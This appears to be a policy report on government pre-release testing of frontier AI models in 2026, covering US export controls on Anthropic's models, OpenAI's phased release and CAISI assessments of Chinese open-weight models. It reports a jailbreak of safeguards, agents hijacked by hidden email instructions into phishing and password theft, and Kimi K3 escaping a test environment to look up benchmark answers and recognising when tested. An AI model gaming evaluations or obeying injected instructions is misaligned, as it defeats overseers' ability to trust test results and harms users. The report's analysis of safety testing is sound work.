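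Repair dates would help show whether providers fix faults faster when the government reports them. A provider could record who reported each serious fault, when the report arrived and when it fixed the fault. If it fixes government-reported faults in two days and equally serious ones reported by the public in 20, the government's involvement probably speeds up repairs. Similar times for both would suggest that the provider fixes faults regardless of who reports them. The government's contribution would then be limited to finding faults that nobody else had reported.

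Random assignment would deal with selection more directly. If testers can't examine every submitted model in depth, they could randomly choose which volunteers get a full examination and which get only automated tests. Both groups would be volunteers, so differences in how careful the companies are should even out between them over enough models. But there are few frontier models each year, and officials would reasonably refuse to leave the depth of testing for an especially dangerous one to chance. The result would also apply only to companies that volunteer.

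The White House's September request may have created a small natural experiment. If the reports are right, Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna missed British testing because of that request, and the companies' caution had little to do with it. An assessor could count the serious safeguard faults found in each model's first 90 days and compare the counts with those for similar models that UK AISI tested before launch. US officials were also to test the three models, so the comparison would measure only what a second government's test adds. With so few models, one bad launch could decide the result.

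## Separating the effect of testing from the effect of government pressure

A provider that changes a model after a government test may be responding to what the testers found or to what officials could do to the provider. In the invented example, more than half of Provider A's benefits from taking part came from the threat of restriction. The same threat can affect which faults a provider repairs and when it launches the model.

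If the provider would have made the change after its own engineers found the fault, without any official knowing about it, then the information was enough to cause the change. If it would have made the change because officials asked for it, without pointing to any fault, then pressure was enough. Sometimes the provider needed both to know about the fault and to be under pressure to fix it.

The US government intervened in two companies' releases within a few weeks in 2026, and the order of events matters.

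| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order that sets up voluntary testing and disclaims any licensing requirement |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic withdraws them worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5. OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
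| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a wide release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI schedules for the next day |

### What the export controls barred

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to partners doing defensive security work. Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top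 AI models* (2026), which cites a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, whom the controls did not bar, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A provider that could check might have kept selling the model at home, but its business customers might still have needed to keep their foreign engineers away from internal tools built on Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

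Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee the bureau had not needed an interagency review either.

The letter's legal basis was weaker than its immediate effect suggests. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted foreign nationals from every country. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether using a model over the internet is an export.

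Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is probably that users could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the Harvard essay, this reply is unconvincing because BIS doesn't treat compiled software as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

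Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat less critical of the government. He called the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggested that some of the model's answers, such as information needed to build hacking tools, might count as controlled technology. He too doubted that remote use was an export, and noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

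### What Anthropic did to get the controls lifted

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it was unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

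The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this particular ability from attackers.

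Government testing did not prevent the dispute. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. Kessler said that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own analysis would show whether it held that view on 12 June.

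During the ban, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so users get more refusals.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who should not have them.

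Anthropic had agreed to search its models for weaknesses, consult officials about later launches and tell them about misuse, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The company's own list of commitments is more detailed:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work beside the testers.
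- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.
- It will provide dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research.
- It will work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation on testing, and some was new. The early access is close to what the government asks of providers in the June order. Anthropic therefore promised to participate more fully in voluntary testing while the government was keeping the company's best models off the market.

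### Whether the scheme is licensing in practice

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but thinks that the steps together did. Conner makes the same charge in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, so the two pieces count as one person's opinion. The article also raises questions that the unpublished framework leaves open, such as whether a company may share a model with a foreign government.

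Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who would give approval, knew what a company had to do to get it.

The argument needs three premises: the government can stop a release, companies believe that it will, and they now wait for approval.

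**The government can stop a release.** This premise is true in the short run, since the government kept Fable off the market for almost three weeks. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system, because the June order relies on no statute that could support one. That objection doesn't apply to export controls, which have their own statutes. A company that thinks Commerce has misread those statutes still has to obey until a judge agrees. Fable had been on sale for three days when the letter came. Winning in court a year later would do little for a product that rivals may overtake within months.

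The power still has limits. Export controls apply to foreign users, so a company with good identity checks could keep selling to Americans. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, which might have given Anthropic a defence.

Companies believe the government will restrict models that bypass the review. The best evidence is Kessler's reply to a congressman who asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway, which is very close to an explicit conditional threat. Industry executives had also told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky.

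It is less clear that taking part in testing removes the risk. Anthropic had submitted Fable for testing and lost it anyway. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the controls came before officials could have set up the order's testing process. On Sacks's account, the government punished Anthropic for refusing to make a change, not for refusing a test. A provider that believed him would expect taking part to protect it only if it also did what officials asked afterwards.

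Companies may also cooperate because they expect to gain. Just Security suggests that the leading firms want a partnership with the White House that labels them and their customers "trusted" and disadvantages smaller competitors. It cites a news report that OpenAI planned to press for compulsory evaluations. Anthropic objected to the June letter but said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by law. Neither company seems to accept testing only because it is afraid to refuse.

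Providers now wait for government approval, and GPT-5.6 is the main example. OpenAI showed the government the models before launch and then, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. It accepted the process as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests that it did not expect a wide release to go smoothly without the government's cooperation.

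CAISI tested the models further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited one source as saying that the administration had then given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

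Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI may have had the legal right to launch on 26 June and still have judged it wiser to wait until officials had no more objections. Conner says the green light formalised government approval of releases, but one anonymous source and a 13-day delay are not enough evidence for that claim. CNBC published further evidence in mid-July in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter who said officials had begun to decide which companies could use new models early. The White House again said that it did not give approvals.

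The first premise is well supported and the second fairly well. The third rests mostly on one launch, and because the August framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how later launches went. The system also falls slightly short of licensing, which normally comes with known rules and some assurance that the authorities won't change their minds within days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and applied after the fact.

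### How the Pentagon's dispute reached commercial customers

The government had already penalised Anthropic once in 2026, in a dispute unrelated to testing. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Read literally, that would have stopped contractors from selling computing power to Anthropic as well as from buying Claude.

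On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It told the appeals court in Washington that the designation would probably hurt its revenue and its standing with investors (So, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, 2026). In April the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", but they refused to suspend the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In their order, they described the harm as "relatively contained" and gave more weight to the defence department's control over how it obtains AI (*US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

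A California judge had meanwhile blocked a wider government ban. As a result, MeriTalk explained, contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it for other customers. In the earlier example of a provider with revenue of 1,000, narrowing a ban this way cut the revenue at risk from 320 to 95. The real loss could fall between these figures, since some contractors would rather drop a product entirely than keep it out of one part of the business.

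The courts still disagree about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lin's ruling remained in effect.

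The appeals court's reasoning could matter to any provider with government customers. The 2018 law behind the surviving designation concerns people who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the law covers only hostile actors, but the majority held that motive was irrelevant. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a contractor could now become a supply-chain risk by openly enforcing its own contract terms. The dissenting judge made much the same point.

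Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

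No government has been shown to have used such a designation against a company for refusing a model test. The case matters to the testing scheme because other providers saw how a dispute with one department could harm a company. It also shows the limits of pressure, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions and went to court. Anthropic continued to work with other parts of the government on testing throughout the Pentagon dispute, but this cooperation did not end the dispute.

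### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government.

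In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They also withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms.

This request went further than the June order, which concerns access to finished or nearly finished models. The agency that sets the order's secret threshold reportedly wanted a say in what companies research. The companies took some of the precautions it wanted but did not publicly accept the main request. They might have restricted access anyway, because a leak could have harmed their own systems along with everyone else's.

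### Which changes to credit to testing

The table assigns each change to its most likely cause.

| Change | What someone had found | Pressure at the time | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's way round Fable's safeguards | A legal order with penalties | Pressure |
| Fable's new classifier | The same | Both models under export controls | The finding and the pressure together |
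| Anthropic's promise of wider early access | Nothing that required it | Both models under export controls | Probably pressure |
| GPT-5.6's limited preview | No published finding | A government request, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic | The request, though fear's part in it is unclear |
| Date of GPT-5.6's wide release | Unpublished CAISI results | Continuing talks with officials | Unclear |
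| Limits on access to the cryptography findings | The companies' own discoveries | The NSA's reported request | Unclear |

The classifier is the hardest of these to judge. Anthropic considered the fault minor and knew that fixing it would annoy legitimate users, so by the earlier repair calculation it might well have left the fault alone. Once the fault was keeping its newest model off the market, almost any repair was worthwhile. Government testers did not find the fault. Anthropic learned what to fix from Amazon's report, and the ban probably determined how soon and how thoroughly it made the repair. If Sacks is right that the company first refused, the evidence that pressure mattered is stronger.

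OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.6 before the government's request are unusually well documented. On the day of the limited preview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The government's request therefore changed the release. The reason for the request is less certain. Officials had seen the models' capabilities, so test results may have worried them, but OpenAI's announcement mentions no fault that they reported. The announcement also gives OpenAI's own uncertainty about the models as one reason for a "phased release", which does not fit easily with Altman's remark.

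Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the company considered what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would otherwise have refused. OpenAI had worked with CAISI since 2024 and might have accepted a short delay to stay on good terms.

The government's motive for the June controls is just as uncertain. According to Steptoe, Ball could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic in particular or were simply extreme about national security. If the controls mainly continued the Pentagon dispute, other providers on better terms with the administration have less to fear from a similar fault than Anthropic's experience suggests.

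OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 is still easier to attribute to testing than any change in the table, because CAISI found the flaws itself and there is no sign that officials had threatened the company.

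## Judging the effect on foreign providers that stay outside

When details of the August framework leaked, a source familiar with the discussions told Axios that it relied on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces". The source added, "China doesn't care about that." The remark implies that the scheme has no effect on Chinese providers.

The argument is partly right. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, called the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said it was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. But the government can test a model without the company's agreement. Customers, hosting companies and officials considering restrictions can then read the findings.

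### What Chinese companies have at stake in Washington

The premise that the scheme works through goodwill is incomplete, because companies might also take part out of fear. A Chinese company that didn't care what Washington thought of it might still submit a model if doing so protected it from something.

Moonshot has a lot to lose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August article by a former State Department official, adds that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that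 Chinese companies had done so but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Testing the next Kimi model's hacking ability would not answer either accusation. So although Moonshot has something to lose, as far as outsiders can tell it faces no threat that it could avert by submitting a model. This explains its absence from US testing better than indifference does.

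The other premise, that Chinese companies do not want US goodwill, does not hold equally for all of them. Alibaba, which is listed in New York, and MiniMax, which has American customers, have more reason than Z.ai to stay on good terms with the US government. But Z.ai does want the trust of foreign programmers. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August, it promised to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process", which Baptista and Chen of Reuters compared to the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access programme for Mythos. A critical report from a US agency could damage that trust even if Z.ai never dealt with the agency.

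### How CAISI tests a model without permission

CAISI needs little from a developer once a model's weights are public, as its study of GLM-5.2 shows. It downloaded the weights and ran them with the settings Z.ai recommends. It chose a compressed version that stores each weight in eight bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. CAISI also matched two of Z.ai's published scores, which let it check that the compression had not made the model worse.

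CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to set out its answers to mathematics problems. Without the prompt, scores on those problems were 5–10% lower. A careless tester could have reported the lower scores and made the model look weaker than it was.

CAISI ran the model itself, which kept its test questions from the developer. The study therefore tested the model without any filters that Z.ai's service may apply. CAISI warned that tests through a hosted service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

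### The five assessments

CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models by August 2026. The first, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered three DeepSeek models. The second covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the third covered DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The GLM-5.2 study and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI followed in July 2026.

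| Model | Date | Main result | Safeguards | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1** | Published 30 September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models | About eight months after R1's release |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | Published 12 December 2025 | Strongest Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1 | No results reported | 36 days after release |
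| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | Published 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models | No results reported | Tested in April, probably within a month of release |
| **GLM-5.2** | Completed 8 July 2026 | Probably the strongest open-weight model at its release; hacking ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks | Completed 22 days after release |
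| **Kimi K3** | Published 23 July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench, but never ran code of its choice on the target | Did not prevent exploit-building or simulated attacks | Seven days after launch, four days before the weights |

All five came after the company had put the model on sale or published its weights. The first could have come sooner. The *Just Security* author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then "languish[ed] internally for months" while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated, so companies could hardly use them.

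The Kimi K3 assessment is the only one that could have influenced a decision to publish weights. The institutes did not explain how they got access, writing only that Moonshot's "hosting setup" had limited which tests they could run. They most likely used the public service, as any customer could. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* announced a plan to run the institute's usual tests on K3 once the weights were public, which suggests that UK AISI did not expect Moonshot to hand them over earlier. But nothing published rules out a private arrangement.

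Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to an independent audit by Anzen Research, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that they arrived "as promised". But the licence requires any company that sells hosted models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This restriction looks more like protection for Moonshot's own hosting business than a response to the tests, since a criminal would ignore the licence.

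The findings also gave Moonshot little reason to delay. K3 was well behind the leading closed models. On ExploitBench, those models ran code of their choice in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. However, K3 finished a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

### Whether the reports changed later models

If the reports had an effect, it should show up in each company's next model. DeepSeek was the first company CAISI examined, but its models are hard to compare. CAISI's May 2026 report on V4 Pro has no safeguard results to compare with the 94% for R1-0528. CAISI later used V4 as a comparison in the GLM-5.2 study, but with different requests and a different set of jailbreaks. When UK AISI tested V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

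Z.ai changed more for GLM-5.3. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also limited the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users and held back the weights for about two weeks of security assessments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying weights.

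Safety was a new reason for delaying the release of weights, but Moonshot had planned to release K3's weights 11 days after the model's launch before CAISI published anything on GLM-5.2. Companies also have commercial reasons to wait, because they can sell hosted access for a few days without competition from other hosts.

Z.ai also began publishing hacking scores. CAISI had noted that the company reported only general ability scores for GLM-5.2. Four weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, one of the tests CAISI had used. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists scores on the same test of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, which match the joint assessment's figures after rounding. Z.ai may well have read that assessment, or Z.ai and the assessors may simply have run the same public benchmark. The scores also served as advertising, since Z.ai used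 them to present GLM-5.3 as a challenger to Mythos.

CAISI's finding did not make Z.ai's models less able to hack. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score after Z.ai deliberately rewarded it in training for finding security flaws. Much of that training probably happened before CAISI's study came out.

Moonshot tried a different remedy with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October with plans to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that its models got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the practice set, and removed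 both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by testing two versions of the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version got the source code, a hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the 57-point rise that the new training would otherwise have produced.

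In December, British testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking and matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one of these networks, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). That difference isn't meaningful with so few attempts, but the two models clearly performed at a similar level. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

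K3.1 Pro also refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, and the testers did not need a jailbreak. The institutes had reported much the same weakness in K3 in July. The two results are the closest thing to a repeat test of one company's safeguards after a government report, and they show no improvement in refusals. Moonshot may have decided that refusals were not worth the effort, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. Adding knowledge that a model never learned takes more work, so cutting material from the training data was arguably the more useful response for an open-weight model.

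Neither company has publicly credited the institutes with these changes. In Maier's account, Moonshot based the cuts on its own measurements. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company could have adopted that principle without any outside test. Moonshot had other reasons to be careful by October. K3 was criticized in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that month that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

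Changes in Chinese companies' safeguards would not be enough to show whether CAISI's reports had an effect. Safeguards might improve because the companies are maturing and face many other pressures, and safeguards that stayed the same or got worse might have been worse still without the reports. CAISI could get better evidence by running one fixed set of safeguard tests on every new model from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and on models from Chinese companies it has not written about. If the companies it had criticised improved faster on the faults it reported, that would be fairly good evidence of an effect. If all of them improved at the same rate, something else was probably responsible.

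### Whether the reports changed who uses the models

The figures on use are also hard to interpret. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's first report, so use was growing fast before customers could read the findings. Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month. CAISI published its report on Kimi after that month had ended, so the report can't have caused the low number.

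The most striking rise came in August 2026, when GLM-5.3-Flash topped OpenRouter under the name Ox-Alpha, about a month after the GLM-5.2 assessment. Users could not have connected Ox-Alpha with a report on Z.ai, so its rise is poor evidence that customers ignored CAISI. A better measure would be how many users kept using the model after Z.ai identified itself.

Ordinary growth can hide a report's effect. Suppose use of a model rises from 100 units in June to 150 in July, and a critical report appears at the end of July. In August, use rises another 30%, to 195. If growth had continued at 50% a month, use would have reached 225, so the report might have cut August use by 13%. A price rise or a new competitor could have caused the same shortfall. To tell these causes apart, an analyst would need several comparable models, some with reports and some without.

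If any finding drove customers away from DeepSeek, it was probably that agents built on its models were easier to hijack than leading US models. A business loses little directly if its model helps a stranger write malware, but it could lose a great deal if an attacker hijacks the model by hiding instructions in an email. In the first assessment, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow such instructions. In the simulated tests, some of these agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

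On the same kind of risk, the GLM-5.2 study was good news for Z.ai, because none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on its model. CAISI also said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Anthropic models that performed similarly. A buyer could reasonably read these reports as a recommendation.

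Large hosting companies could act on the findings for their customers, but there is little sign that they have. *Just Security* identified only one, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have done its own testing of a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's current documentation leaves customers to assess the risks of models that Microsoft does not sell directly.

### Weaknesses in CAISI's methods

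CAISI has a conflict of interest because it both tests Chinese models and promotes American ones. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese company could reasonably doubt that CAISI would evaluate it impartially, and foreign customers might discount a sound finding because of how Lutnick presented it.

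The published results are less one-sided than the press release. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable US model, then found in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro generally cost less. CAISI also chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, so it could not pick only those that made the model look bad.

Its finding that V4 Pro was eight months behind is more precise than the evidence allows. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put the model about two months behind. CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one ability score for each model, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. On its scale, the chance that a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* is

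1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400)).

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. But the method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability at everything. On one set of mathematics problems, both models scored 96%. On hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks. A bank that wants help with spreadsheets should draw a different conclusion from these results than an official worried about cyberattacks, and the "eight months" figure is not a very good guide for either.

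Some of the tests are private, which keeps companies from training on the answers but also means outsiders can't repeat the work. Private tests may be the main reason CAISI's results for DeepSeek were lower than the company's own.

When CAISI compared safeguards in the GLM-5.2 study, it tested US models with their outer filters on and Chinese open-weight models without any. That is the right comparison for a company choosing between an American hosted service and a Chinese model on its own servers, but a poor way to judge how careful the developers are, because no developer can force filters on people who download its weights. Comparing the Chinese models with American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would help separate the effect of publishing weights from the effect of who built the model.

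The assessments also leave out a lot. Anzen Research pointed out that the joint K3 tests covered hacking ability but not the model's tendency to misbehave on its own initiative. Its audit found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently in a test, governments and customers can't rely fully on the result. The same problem arises with non-Chinese models and with testers other than CAISI.

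### What Chinese companies face at home

Chinese providers that avoid voluntary US testing still undergo compulsory review in China. Rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising the public to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) compares this with CAISI's agreements, because both governments want to see powerful models early. But the Chinese system is closely tied to censorship and state supervision, so a model could pass because it avoids forbidden political topics and still be easy to use for hacking.

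These rules probably do not stop a company from submitting an unreleased model abroad, because they cover services for the public, not private tests. They could still discourage it, because a company that depends on its regulator's approval might not want that regulator to learn that the NSA had the model first. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data security and state secrets, could also apply, depending on what the company handed over.

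China's export controls could be a more direct obstacle. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. The draft cited risks to infrastructure, defence and government systems. The same kind of concern led the US government to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

The effect of the draft would depend on how a company gave foreign testers access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. So Z.ai could probably let CAISI send questions to an unreleased model on servers in China, but sending the weights to a laboratory in Maryland could require a licence. Testers often ask for a version without trained-in refusals. For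 a strong coding model, that version would be the hardest to get approved because nothing would stop it from writing malware.

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. If that exemption survives, CAISI could freely download a model the day after its release, but the developer might have needed permission to send CAISI the same file a month earlier. Chinese law would then discourage access before release, when a test could do the most good. The draft also includes a promise of simpler licensing for open-source exports, which might reduce the problem if it covered models that companies were about to publish. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

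The draft appeared about a week before Moonshot announced its cuts to K3.1 Pro. The draft is unlikely to have caused the cuts, because Moonshot would have had to retrain the model and repeat its tests within days. Moonshot might have known beforehand what the ministry was planning, but there is no public evidence of this.

### Whether the scheme helps Chinese competitors

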